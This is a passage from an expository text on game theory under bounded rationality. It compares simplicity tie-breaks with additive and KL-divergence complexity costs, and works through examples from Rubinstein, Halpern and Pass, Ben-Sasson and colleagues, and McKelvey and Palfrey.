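We can still represent this ranking with numbers, though not by subtracting a complexity penalty from the payoff. There are finitely many machines of each size, so we can list them all, starting with the smallest. We then give each machine in turn a number above those of the earlier machines ranked below it and below those of the earlier machines ranked above it. This is always possible because there is another number between any two. But the numbers represent only the order, not how much payoff the agent would give up for a simpler policy, which is none when simplicity is only a tie-breaker.

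If payoffs can take every value in a range, no utility function can represent the tie-break. Suppose there is a simple way and a complicated way to earn each payoff between 0 and 1. A utility function would have to give the simple way a higher number, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different payoffs can't overlap, because every option with a higher payoff must rank above every option with a lower one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as payoffs. That is impossible, because the fractions can be listed one after another and the numbers between 0 and 1 can't.

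### Tie-breaks and small risks

A range of payoffs like this appears once chance is involved, even with only three outcomes. Expected utility theory relies on an axiom called continuity, which requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain, if the chance of C is small enough.

Let A be a payoff of 3 from a one-state machine, B a payoff of 3 from a two-state machine, and C a payoff of 0 from a one-state machine. An agent who uses simplicity only to break ties in payoff prefers A to B because A is simpler, and B to C because B has the higher payoff. A gamble that gives C with probability $\varepsilon$ and A otherwise has an expected payoff of $3(1-\varepsilon)$. This is below 3 for every positive $\varepsilon$, so the agent prefers B to the gamble even if the chance of C is one in a billion.

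No expected utility function can represent that choice. It would have to satisfy $v(A)>v(B)>v(C)$, but as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the expected utility of the gamble approaches $v(A)$ and eventually exceeds $v(B)$. With an additive penalty of 0.01 per state, for example, the agent accepts the gamble when the chance of C is less than one in 300.

An agent who uses simplicity only to break ties can still compare any two gambles, and her preferences never form a cycle. A designer may even want such preferences. In *Endogenous games with goals*, Turrini (2018) studies artificial agents that put an assigned goal first and consider secondary matters, such as time or power, only when the goal isn't at stake. But such preferences are an odd description of a person who dislikes effort. The tie-breaker would run a machine with two million states to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a lower payoff, although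 most people accept larger risks to avoid a short walk.

Turrini also considers a way to turn goal-first preferences into ordinary utilities. A "boost factor" raises the value of every outcome in which an agent reaches its goal, until the worst of these is better than the best outcome without the goal. Turrini notes that the size of the boost also determines how much risk the agent will take to reach the goal. The new utility function therefore ranks guaranteed outcomes in the same order as the original preference but can rank gambles differently. The same is true of a utility function with a small penalty for complexity.

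### Equilibrium for any optimiser

Nash equilibrium doesn't depend on maximisation as much as its usual definition suggests. If we hold the other players' choices fixed, player $i$ faces a task that assigns a result to each of her own options. Write $u_i^x$ for this task when the players have chosen the combination $x$. Then $x$ is an equilibrium if

$$x_i\in\psi_i(u_i^x)\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

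Hedges and colleagues call a set of choices a selection equilibrium when each player's current option is one that her optimiser would return. If every optimiser maximises the player's own payoff, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The definition also covers players of different kinds. Suppose one player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma is a maximiser and the other is a satisficer who accepts any action at least as good for him as cooperating. The maximiser defects. Defecting always earns the satisficer more than cooperating, so he accepts both actions. The game therefore has two equilibria, and the satisficer cooperates in one of them, whereas two maximisers would always defect.

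The definition of selection equilibrium requires the player's option itself to be acceptable, not just its result. In their 2015 paper, Hedges and colleagues compare it with a looser version, which requires only that the current result be one that an acceptable option would produce. The two versions give the same equilibria for consequentialist optimisers, but the looser one can accept too much for other players. If all three judges want to have voted for the winner, the looser version accepts all eight combinations of votes, including those in which one judge voted for the loser. Selection equilibrium accepts only the two unanimous votes.

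A preference for simplicity causes the same difficulty. When two tie-breakers both use grim trigger, each earns 3 and would still earn 3 after switching to always cooperate. The pair therefore counts as an equilibrium under the looser version, even though both players would rather switch because always cooperate is simpler. If agents care about their policies, the definition of equilibrium must depend on those policies.

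### What changes when agents interact

Hedges (2016) observes in *Towards compositional game theory* that two perfect maximisers usually don't form a system that maximises. Mutual defection in the single-round prisoner's dilemma is an example.

Two maximisers don't have to be consequentialist as a pair, either. In the repeated game, each player gets 3 whether both use grim trigger or both always cooperate. But if the players care only about payoff, only the first pair of policies is an equilibrium, because either player could get 4 by defecting against one who always cooperates. An observer who treated the two players as one agent might conclude that it cares about its policies for their own sake, when neither player does. A group's choice between policies with equal payoffs is therefore weak evidence about what its members value.

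Interaction can even leave agents without a stable choice. Hedges calls an optimiser total if it returns at least one option for every task. A maximiser with two options is total, since one of them must be at least as good as the other. In matching pennies, two such players each put down a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Either player would have an obvious choice if the other's coin were fixed. But in each of the four combinations, the loser would want to turn their coin over, so none is an equilibrium.

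Randomising helps players who maximise expected utility. If both put down heads half the time, each wins half the time whatever she does, so neither has a reason to change. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium of this kind. His theorem assumes expected utility, so it doesn't cover players who use tie-breaks.

Turrini gives an example in which a lexicographic preference leaves no equilibrium. Row chooses up or down, and Column chooses left or right.

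| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | Row reaches her goal | Column reaches his goal |
| **Down** | Column reaches his goal, and Row gets a payoff of 1 | Row reaches her goal |

All other payoffs are 0. Each player first compares the probability of reaching the goal, and looks at expected payoff only if the probabilities are equal. If Column is more likely to play one side than the other, Row has a single best reply, and Column then wants to switch to the side where that reply fails. If Column plays left and right equally often, Row reaches her goal half the time with either choice, so she compares expected payoffs. These are 0 for up and 0.5 for down, so she plays down every time. Column then prefers to play left every time instead of playing both sides equally often.

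A preference for simplicity can also leave matching pennies without an equilibrium, even when players can randomise. Suppose the first player wins if the coins match, finds heads slightly more effort than tails, and considers effort only when her chances of winning are equal. If the second player randomises evenly, she always plays tails, and he responds by always playing heads. If he favours one side, she always plays that side, and he does better by switching to the other.

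Her utility function could instead include a penalty for effort. A win is worth 1 to her, a loss is worth 0, and playing heads subtracts 0.1. If the second player plays heads with probability $q$, heads gives her $q-0.1$ and tails gives her $1-q$. These are equal when $q$ is 0.55, so there is an equilibrium in which he plays heads 55% of the time and she plays it 50% of the time. A smaller penalty moves his probability closer to 50%, but an equilibrium exists at every penalty between 0 and 1, so even a very small one can't reproduce the tie-break in this game.

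## Complexity as a cost subtracted from payoff

Matching pennies had an equilibrium when the first player counted effort as a penalty on her winnings. That penalty was an additive cost. In the general model, player $i$ chooses a policy $\sigma_i$, possibly a random one, to maximise

$$U_i(\sigma)=u_i(\sigma)-c_i(\sigma_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the combination of everyone's policies, $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff, and $c_i$ is the cost of her own policy in the same units. The cost could be money, time, or a price per state multiplied by the number of states.

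The cost applies to a whole policy, not to a single action. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows why this matters with a guessing game. Suppose a player will see a long number and may say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If testing the number costs $2 in computing time, her best policy is to decline every time, because testing would leave her with nothing. Yet for any given number, either "always answer prime" or "always answer not prime" would earn $2 without calculation, because a policy that only has to be right about one number doesn't need to test it. So declining is no longer best once we take the number she sees as given, whereas in an ordinary game a player's best policy is still best given her private information.

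### Two chess programs

Costs can reverse the outcome of a game even when both players face the same prices. *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, by Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, gives an example in which two people prepare to play computer chess for a $100,000 prize. Each chooses a program without knowing the other's choice. Program A costs $10,000 and program B, which is stronger, costs $50,000. The table shows White's chance of winning, ignoring draws, followed by the expected net earnings of White and Black in thousands of dollars.

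| | Black uses A | Black uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **White uses A** | 55% (45, 35) | 13% (3, 37) |
| **White uses B** | 93% (43, −3) | 51% (1, −1) |

White wins more often than Black if they use the same program. Switching from A to B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, whichever program Black uses. That gain is worth $38,000, but B costs $40,000 more than A, so White always prefers A. The same switch raises Black's chance by 42 points, which is worth $42,000, so Black always prefers B. In the only equilibrium, White uses A, Black uses B, and White loses 87% of the time. Black also earns $34,000 more than White after costs.

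The example depends on a narrow range of prices. If B cost less than $38,000 extra, both players would buy it and White would win 51% of the time. If it cost more than $42,000 extra, neither would, and White would win 55%. Between those prices, a small difference in how much each player gains from the better program determines who buys it, and the purchase affects who wins far more than the advantage of moving first does.

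### What survives the costs

Before costs, the chess match is a constant-sum game, because the players' payoffs always add up to $100,000. A zero-sum game is the special case where the total is zero. Two-player constant-sum games are unusually easy to analyse, because each player has policies that guarantee a certain share of the total, and any such policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any such policy for the other. Once the players subtract their costs, the total is no longer constant. It is $80,000 if both choose A and $0 if both choose B.

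Ben-Sasson and colleagues recover most of these properties by imagining that each player pays the cost to the opponent instead of to a software company. White's earnings in thousands would then be 55 if both use A, 51 if both use B, and 53 otherwise, and Black would get the rest of the 100, so the total is constant again. A player's own choice of program doesn't affect how much the opponent pays them, so this game has the same best responses and equilibria as the original.

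Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that a finite two-player constant-sum game with costs always has an equilibrium, and that any equilibrium policy for one player still forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. But the players' payoffs can differ between these equilibria. In one example, each player has four policies, with costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first player is indifferent between her two lowest-cost policies, because the second wins just enough extra to offset its higher cost. If she picks the second, her opponent is worse off by 1, since in a constant-sum game her extra winnings come from him.

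Two simple kinds of learning lead to equilibrium in two-player constant-sum games, with or without complexity costs. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's past frequencies of play. A no-regret method guarantees that, in the long run, a player does at least as well as she would have done with any one fixed policy. Some no-regret methods require a player to know only her own options and past payoffs, so she doesn't need to know the other player's costs.

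Complexity costs cause even fewer problems in potential games. A potential game has a single function $\Phi$ such that whenever one player changes policy, the change in her payoff equals the change in $\Phi$. An example is commuters choosing routes through a city where each road gets slower as more of them use it. If they switch routes one at a time, and only when it saves time, each switch increases $\Phi$. There are finitely many combinations of routes, so the switching must stop at an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

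Drivers also dislike complicated routes. Ben-Sasson and colleagues suggest a cost equal to a fixed number times the square of the number of turns. If that number is half a minute, two turns cost 2 minutes and six turns cost 18, so a driver won't take the six-turn route to save ten minutes. The game is still a potential game, because we can subtract everyone's costs from the old function:

$$\Phi'(\sigma)=\Phi(\sigma)-\sum_i c_i(\sigma_i).$$

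In a constant-sum game, a player with an advantage earns at least as much as the opponent at equilibrium. This need not hold once the cost of complexity is subtracted from payoffs. In the chess match, White has the advantage but earns less than Black.

### When lower costs hurt

*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) uses the following game to show that a player can also end up worse off when her own costs fall. The payoffs before costs always add up to 6.

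| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 6, 0 | 2, 4 |
| **Row plays down** | 4, 2 | 1, 5 |

Suppose that up costs Row 1.5, right costs Column 3.5, and the other actions are free. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time, and Row gets 2.5 on average after costs. Now suppose up becomes free for Row. Up is then better for Row than down whatever Column does, so Row always plays up, Column responds by always playing right, and Row gets only 2. When up had a cost, Column couldn't count on Row to play it and sometimes played left, which is better for Row.

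Seeman proves that this can't happen in a two-player constant-sum game if the other player's policies all cost the same. In other games, it can happen even then. Suppose two people each hope the other will factor a large number. A person who factors it gets 1, a person who leaves it to the other gets 3, and each loses 10 if neither does it. If the first person's computer can't do the job, the second has to, and the first gets 3. If the first person gets a better computer for free, there are new equilibria in which she gets only 1. So she may prefer to keep the old one, provided the other person knows she has it.

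### Charging for randomness

Every game so far has had an equilibrium, but Halpern and Pass show that rock-paper-scissors has none if randomising is penalised more than playing a fixed action. In their example, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Playing a fixed action subtracts 1 from the payoff, and any policy that randomises subtracts 2.

In rock-paper-scissors without complexity costs, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. With costs, each player would average −2 by doing this. Either could do better by always playing rock, which would still win, lose and draw equally often but cost 1 less. The opponent would then switch to always playing paper, the first player would respond with scissors, and they would keep switching. No other pair of policies is an equilibrium either.

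1. Suppose a player randomises. Her expected payoff is a weighted average of what each of her actions would earn against the opponent's policy, so at least one of those actions earns as much as the average.
2. If she always plays that action, her payoff doesn't fall and her cost drops by 1. The random policy was therefore not a best response, so neither player can randomise in an equilibrium.
3. If neither player randomises, at least one of them isn't winning. That player can switch to the action that beats the opponent's, at no extra cost, so this isn't an equilibrium either.

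The same proof works for any positive penalty on randomising, as long as the three fixed actions carry equal penalties. Halpern and Pass use a slightly different second step, in which the player switches to the action that beats the opponent's most likely one. This step works with a penalty of 1 but may not with a small one. For example, against someone who plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 39% and paper 21%, the player would switch to paper, which earns only 0.01 on average, while rock earns 0.18.

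An equilibrium can disappear even if randomness has no direct cost. In a second version of the game, the first 10,000 steps of calculation are free and later steps are not. The players can randomize only by tossing a fair coin. After any fixed number of tosses, every probability they can produce is a whole number divided by a power of two, which is never exactly a third. To get exact thirds, they could toss twice, assign three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and start again after the fourth. But this procedure has no upper limit on its length and can run past the free steps, so its expected cost is above zero, and a player would do better with a fixed action. If both players stay within the free steps, at least one can exploit the other's slightly uneven odds.

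Halpern and Pass don't see this as a flaw in the model, since people do find it hard to randomise. They cite a study of professional tennis in which servers switched between left and right more often than they would by chance. They also point out that exploiting such a pattern takes an opponent effort. If that effort outweighs the gain from predicting the next serve, imperfect randomising can be part of an equilibrium.

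Complexity costs can't so easily rule out a weaker form of stability, the $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. This is a combination of policies from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. If randomising lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, then playing each action a third of the time is a 0.01-equilibrium. Each player could gain 0.01 by changing to a fixed action, but might not switch for so small a gain.

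Halpern and Pass prove that a full equilibrium exists if players choose from a finite set of machines that don't themselves randomise, there are finitely many possible pieces of private information, and a computer can calculate the game's payoffs and probabilities to any accuracy. Players must also be able to pick a machine at random, with only the complexity of the machine they pick subtracted from their payoff. The probabilities required for an equilibrium could be numbers that no computer can produce, but Halpern and Pass show that at least one equilibrium avoids this problem. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The chess match would have the same equilibrium however much randomising reduced a player's payoff, because each player has one program that is better whatever the opponent does.

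### Why the price of a mixture matters

The two models give different results for rock-paper-scissors because they calculate the cost of random policies differently. In Ben-Sasson and colleagues' model, a random policy's cost is the average cost of the policies it mixes, weighted by their probabilities. A chess player who tosses a coin to choose between the two programs expects to pay $30,000, halfway between their prices. Such costs change only the numbers in the payoff table, so Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game.

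The cost doesn't have to be an exact average. A cost function is convex if a mixture of two policies never costs more than the average of the two. In symbols, for any policies $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$c\big(t\sigma+(1-t)\sigma'\big)\le t\,c(\sigma)+(1-t)\,c(\sigma').$$

Suppose that $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are both best responses, each worth $M$ after costs. The expected payoff of a mixture is the weighted average of their payoffs, and its cost is at most the weighted average of their costs, so the mixture is worth at least $M$. Since $M$ is the maximum, the mixture is also a best response, and the set of best responses is therefore convex. If the cost also changes continuously with the probabilities, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game.

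The complexity cost in rock-paper-scissors isn't convex, because a coin toss between rock and paper costs 2 while each action alone costs 1. Against an opponent who plays each action equally often, rock, paper and scissors are all best responses, but no mixture of them is. Only one mixture could make the opponent willing to play this way, and the player won't use it because it isn't a best response.

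The surcharge is also discontinuous, since it is a full unit higher for playing rock 99.9% of the time than for always playing rock. But there would be no equilibrium even without this jump. Suppose the surcharge is instead proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness that is zero for a fixed action and rises smoothly as the probabilities become more even. The cost is now continuous but still not convex. The three-step proof still applies, because any randomising adds a surcharge and can't produce a higher payoff than the best fixed action.

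Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, studied the same problem for players whose preferences over gambles don't follow expected utility theory. An equilibrium exists if their preferences are continuous and quasiconcave, which means that if two gambles are each at least as good as some third, so is any mixture of the two. Players with the opposite preference would pay to avoid randomising, and may have no Nash equilibrium. In one experiment that Crawford reviews, 45% of the observations were inconsistent with expected utility. Of these, 59% fitted a liking for mixtures and 41% a dislike. (The gambles were over money, so this is only indirect evidence about what people would pay to avoid a random policy.)

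Crawford's solution is to separate a player's choice from what others believe about it. In an "equilibrium in beliefs", each player may be uncertain about what the other will do, but gives positive probability only to the other's best responses. In rock-paper-scissors with the surcharge, suppose each player thinks the other is equally likely to play any of the three actions. All three fixed actions are then best responses, so these beliefs meet the definition. Each player picks an action without randomizing, and only the opponent is uncertain about which one it will be. If the players' preferences are quasiconcave, an equilibrium in beliefs is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

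### Paying to depart from a default

One widely used cost makes randomising cheaper instead of more expensive. Suppose an agent has a default policy $\pi_0$, which gives each action the probability it would have if the agent gave the decision no thought. The agent pays to depart from it, at a rate $\lambda$ per unit of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\sigma(a)\ln\frac{\sigma(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

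This is zero when $\sigma$ is the default and positive for every other policy. It is also convex, and it is continuous if the default gives every action positive probability.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) shows that, under three assumptions, the cost of settling on one possibility must be a multiple of the negative logarithm of its initial probability. The assumptions are that the cost depends only on that probability, that it is higher for less probable possibilities, and that the total is the same whether the agent settles in one step or several. Under these assumptions, settling on one of four equally likely options costs twice as much as settling on one of two, because the agent can do it by halving the options twice.

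If action $a$ has payoff $u(a)$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_a\sigma(a)u(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

To find the best response, define

$$\sigma^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi_0(b)\,e^{u(b)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $u(a)=\lambda\ln\big(\sigma^*(a)/\pi_0(a)\big)+\lambda\ln Z$. If we substitute this into the expression that the agent maximises, the default cancels and what remains is

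$$\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,\sigma^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's choice. The second is zero when $\sigma=\sigma^*$ and reduces the total otherwise, so $\sigma^*$ is the only best response. The agent therefore multiplies each default probability by $e^{u(a)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose there are two actions with payoffs of 1 and 0, and the default chooses each half the time.

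| Price $\lambda$ | Probability of the better action | Cost of departing from the default | Value after the cost | Value of always choosing the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0.307 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.151 | 0.831 | 0.827 |

When the weight on the complexity penalty is 1, always choosing the better action is worth less than following the default, which yields 0.5 with no penalty. As the weight falls towards zero, the agent chooses the better action almost every time, and as it rises, the agent returns to the default. A bad default still affects the agent's choices at lower weights. If the default chooses the worse action 90% of the time, the agent chooses the better action with probability 0.232 at a weight of 1 and 0.858 at a weight of 0.25.

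### Mistakes that look like costs

With a uniform default, the best response follows the logit formula, which economists often use to describe people who make mistakes. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) builds a theory of games on such mistakes. Players choose better policies more often than worse ones and expect others to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds in this way to the others' actual choice probabilities. With the logit formula, this is a Nash equilibrium between players who subtract a KL cost, measured from a uniform default, from their payoffs. *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) likewise derives the logit formula from a cost subtracted from utility. Choices that look like errors may therefore be optimal once we include the cost of avoiding them.

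In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so the probabilities in the last table apply directly. Each player defects with probability 0.731 at a price of 1 and 0.982 at a price of 0.25. The average payoff is 1.54 at the higher price and 1.04 at the lower one, or 1.43 and 0.89 after subtracting the cost. Both players do better at the higher price because it keeps them closer to the default, which cooperates half the time. If only one player's price fell, that player would gain and the other would lose.

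McKelvey and Palfrey prove that a quantal response equilibrium always exists, and that with the logit formula it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink. In most games, this process selects one Nash equilibrium when there are several. They also fitted the model to data from a variety of experiments. But *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that a good fit may mean little, because the general theory can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any game if the modeller can freely choose how the errors are distributed.

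The logit formula with a uniform default is easier to refute. It never gives a worse action a higher probability than a better one, so a player who cooperates 90% of the time in the single-round prisoner's dilemma contradicts it. But if the modeller may choose the default after seeing the behaviour, the formula can fit any observed policy $\sigma$ that gives every action positive probability, because a default proportional to $\sigma(a)e^{-u(a)/\lambda}$ makes $\sigma$ the best response.

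Additive costs in general have this weakness. As Halpern and Pass acknowledge, a modeller can make almost any combination of policies an equilibrium by putting a high enough cost on everything else. They reply that people do keep using policies they know aren't the best, because switching takes effort. That is plausible, but the model makes a testable prediction only if the costs are estimated from something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Oprea's experiment is one possible source, since it measured the cost of an extra state in a task that wasn't a game. Halpern and Pass also suggest a way to test their explanation of why people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round. If players cooperate because keeping track of the round number is a burden, showing them a counter should change their behaviour.

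### Is the default simple?

The KL cost measures how far a policy departs from the default, which is sometimes a good measure of simplicity. For example, someone deciding each morning whether to take an umbrella might take it half the time by default. If she instead takes it exactly when the forecast is bad, the KL cost is $\lambda\ln 2$ a day, or about $0.69\lambda$, because she replaces a 50/50 choice with a definite one. Developers use the same penalty to keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself.

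But the cost does not depend on how complicated the default is. If the default were a machine with two million states, following it would have zero cost, while replacing it with a one-state machine could have a large one. Always taking an umbrella needs only one state and no forecast, yet with the even default it has the same cost as following the forecast, $\lambda\ln 2$. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform default, random play has zero cost and always playing rock has a cost of $\lambda\ln 3$, or about $1.10\lambda$. This is the reverse of Halpern and Pass's surcharge, and the game has its usual equilibrium again. *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?* (Ortega, 2024) describes the cost as a tax on moving from what one initially believes to what one chooses, which is a better description than a preference for simplicity.

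We can bring the two closer together by choosing a default that favours simple policies. Let the agent choose between whole policies, and let $c(x)$ be the complexity of policy $x$. If the default probability of $x$ is proportional to $e^{-c(x)}$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x\sigma(x)c(x)-H(\sigma)+\text{constant},$$

where $H(\sigma)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice. For an agent that doesn't randomise, this is the ordinary additive cost plus a constant. An agent that does randomise pays the average complexity minus a discount for randomness.

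The discount matters most when two policies have equal payoffs. Suppose the default halves a machine's probability for each extra state. In the running example, always cooperate and always defect then each have a default probability of 1/3, while grim trigger and punish-first each have 1/6. Against grim trigger, always cooperate and grim trigger both earn 3. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the agent stops using the other two machines, but it chooses always cooperate only twice as often as grim trigger. An ordinary additive cost, however small, would make it choose always cooperate every time.

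## Simplicity as a tie-break between equal payoffs

A tie-break for simplicity also makes a player choose always cooperate against grim trigger, but it doesn't reduce his payoff for each state his machine uses. In Rubinstein's model, two players each choose a machine to play the repeated game for them. Each player wants the highest average payoff and prefers a machine with fewer states only when the payoffs are equal. A pair of machines is a tie-break equilibrium when neither player can switch to a machine he prefers.

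Every tie-break equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium in payoffs, because a player who could earn more would switch, even to a strategy that needs more states. The tie-break can thus remove equilibria but not add them. Rubinstein chose it mainly to keep the analysis simple, as an approximation to a penalty per state that is small relative to the payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it removes most of the outcomes that would otherwise be stable.

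### Threats that never come into play

The table shows what a player with this preference chooses against each machine in the running example.

| Opponent's machine | Highest average payoff | Machines that earn it | Choice after the tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 4 | Always defect, punish-first | Always defect |
| Always defect | 1 | Always defect, grim trigger | Always defect |
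| Grim trigger | 3 | Always cooperate, grim trigger | Always cooperate |
| Punish-first | 3 | Punish-first | Punish-first |

Two grim triggers cooperate in every round, so neither machine ever enters its D state. A player can delete that state and still earn 3 with the one-state machine that always cooperates. But the other player can then earn 4 by always defecting, and the best reply to that is to always defect too. Each switch is an improvement for the player who makes it, but together the switches lower both players' payoffs from 3 to 1.

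More elaborate machines don't help. No tie-break equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round:

1. Suppose that two machines do cooperate in every round. If we replace player 1's machine with always cooperate, player 2's machine receives the same inputs as before. It therefore still cooperates in every round, and player 1 still earns 3.
2. Player 1 would therefore rather have always cooperate than any larger machine, and so would player 2. In an equilibrium, both machines would have a single state.
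3. But if both players always cooperate, either can get 4 by always defecting, so this isn't an equilibrium.

Deleting a state that a machine never reaches doesn't change how the game goes, so in a tie-break equilibrium each machine must reach all of its states at some point. Two tit-for-tat machines fail this test in the same way as two grim triggers. Rubinstein compares the lost threats to institutions and human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly. The shopkeeper similarly gives up his delivery record because it has never led him to stop paying, and the wholesaler can then skip deliveries without losing the shopkeeper's business.

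This argument requires each player to be certain about the other. As we saw earlier, even a 1% chance that the opponent always defects gives grim trigger an advantage of 0.01 over always cooperate. Both players then keep the D state, and two grim triggers are in equilibrium again. With an additive penalty of 0.1 per state, they would drop the D state. Whether unused threats disappear therefore depends on how the burden of keeping them compares with the risk of needing them, and a tie-break doesn't weigh one against the other.

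### Punishing before anyone has defected

Two punish-first machines avoid the problem because they punish in the first round, which doesn't affect their long-run average payoff of 3.

This is an equilibrium because no opponent can average more than 3 against punish-first, and averaging 3 takes two states. While the machine is in its C state, cooperating earns 3 and keeps it there. Defecting earns 4 but moves it to D, where it stays until the opponent defects again, for a payoff of 1. An opponent who keeps defecting therefore averages 2.5. Cooperating while the machine is in D earns 0. Of the two one-state machines, always defect averages 2.5 and always cooperate gets 0.

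A larger temptation requires a longer punishment. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5.5 instead of 4. An opponent who alternated between 5.5 and 1 would average 3.25, so one round of punishment would no longer deter her. Two rounds would lower her average to 2.5. The machine then needs two D states, and it has to pass through both at the start of the game; otherwise the player would delete one of them. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, describe such a long opening as a signal of strength.

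Rubinstein wasn't satisfied with such equilibria. Once the first round is over, two punish-first machines never return to D, so a player who could revise his machine at that point would delete that state. Rubinstein therefore proposed a stricter condition, semi-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's machine must be the one he prefers at the start of every round, not just the first. Punish-first fails this condition because from round two onwards its players are in the same position as two grim triggers.

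Threats can still exist under this condition if the players also need the same states for something else. In the following pair of machines, the players take turns exploiting each other.

| Player | State | Next state if the opponent plays C | Next state if the opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | D (start) | C | D |
| | C | D | D |
| **2** | C (start) | D | D |
| | D | C | D |

Player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, then they swap, so each averages 2. A player earns 4 in the D state, which also serves as a threat. If the opponent refuses to cooperate on her turn, the machine stays in D and she gets 1 in every round. Each machine keeps using both of its states, so neither player has an unused state to remove.

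Rubinstein proves that in any semi-perfect equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, either both players always defect or they eventually settle into taking turns like this, though not necessarily equal turns. Lasting mutual cooperation is impossible, and so is any cycle that mixes rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection. For example, suppose both players use two-state machines that alternate between these two outcomes, for an average payoff of 2 each. A player who instead always defects gets 4 whenever the opponent's machine is in its cooperating state. At worst, this moves the machine to its defecting state, where he gets 1 before it returns to cooperating. He therefore averages at least 2.5 with a one-state machine.

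Which of the two definitions applies depends on when players can simplify their machines. If a player has to commit to a machine for the whole game, as a company might when it signs a long contract, a pair of punish-first machines is stable. If he can drop parts of his machine during play, the pair isn't stable, and the highest equal payoff the players can get is 2 each.

### Which payoffs remain

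The folk theorem is a standard result about repeated games between players who care only about payoffs. Any pair of average payoffs that the players can produce is an equilibrium outcome if each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself. In the running example, that guarantee is 1, and these pairs fill a four-sided area with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3), (1, 3⅔) and (3⅔, 1). Requiring the players to use finite machines barely shrinks this set. Rubinstein points out that they can still reach any average that a repeating cycle can produce, by agreeing on the cycle and defecting forever if anyone departs from it.

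The tie-break matters much more. Rubinstein and Abreu use the ordinary definition of equilibrium, in which players choose their machines once. Hernández and Solan explain that Rubinstein and Abreu's result depends on three properties of any equilibrium pair.

1. *The machines are the same size.* To respond as well as possible to a machine with $m$ states, a player only needs to keep track of which state it is in, so he never needs more than $m$ states himself.
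2. *Each machine goes through different states until it has completed a cycle.* If one machine came back to a state too early, a player could leave out the rounds in between and earn the same average with fewer states.
3. *The players' actions match up.* If one player takes the same action in two different rounds, so does the other.

To see why the actions must match up, suppose that player 1 repeats C, C, D while player 2 repeats C, D, C. Player 1 needs only one C state, because she can stay in it until player 2 defects and then move to D for a round. Rubinstein describes this as a "free" service. Player 1 can tell where they are in the cycle from player 2's change of action, so she doesn't need a second C state to count the rounds.

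With two actions, matching means that the players either always take the same action as each other or always take opposite ones. The first kind of play gives them equal averages, from 1 to 3. The second gives averages that add up to 4, such as 2.5 and 1.5, with each player's above 1. The tie-break therefore reduces the four-sided area to two lines. Rubinstein and Abreu prove that the equilibrium payoffs lie on the diagonals of the payoff table in every symmetric game with two players and two actions, and they call the effect on the set of equilibria a "striking discontinuity".

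One deal that disappears has player 1 cooperating in every round and player 2 cooperating in every second round, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. The folk theorem allows this deal because both players get more than 1. But player 1 always does the same thing, so she needs only one state. Once she simplifies her strategy to always cooperating, player 2 has no reason to cooperate.

### When a small price brings the payoffs back

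The tie-break is meant to approximate a very small penalty per state, and a small penalty does have the same effect if each player chooses a single machine. But Hernández and Solan prove that, with a small penalty, the payoffs in the folk theorem return if players can pick their machines at random. Every pair of averages in the four-sided area is then the limit of equilibrium payoffs as the penalty falls to zero.

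Hernández and Solan's example has average payoffs of 7/6 for player 1 and 19/6 for player 2. The players repeat a six-round cycle in which both defect once, both cooperate twice, and player 1 cooperates three times while player 2 defects. The players' actions don't match one-to-one, so a tie-break for simplicity rules out this cycle when each player chooses a single machine. In Hernández and Solan's equilibrium, the machines start with a long punishment phase, then play a long, fixed sequence of actions called the "babbling" phase, and then run the six-round cycle by reusing some of the babbling states.

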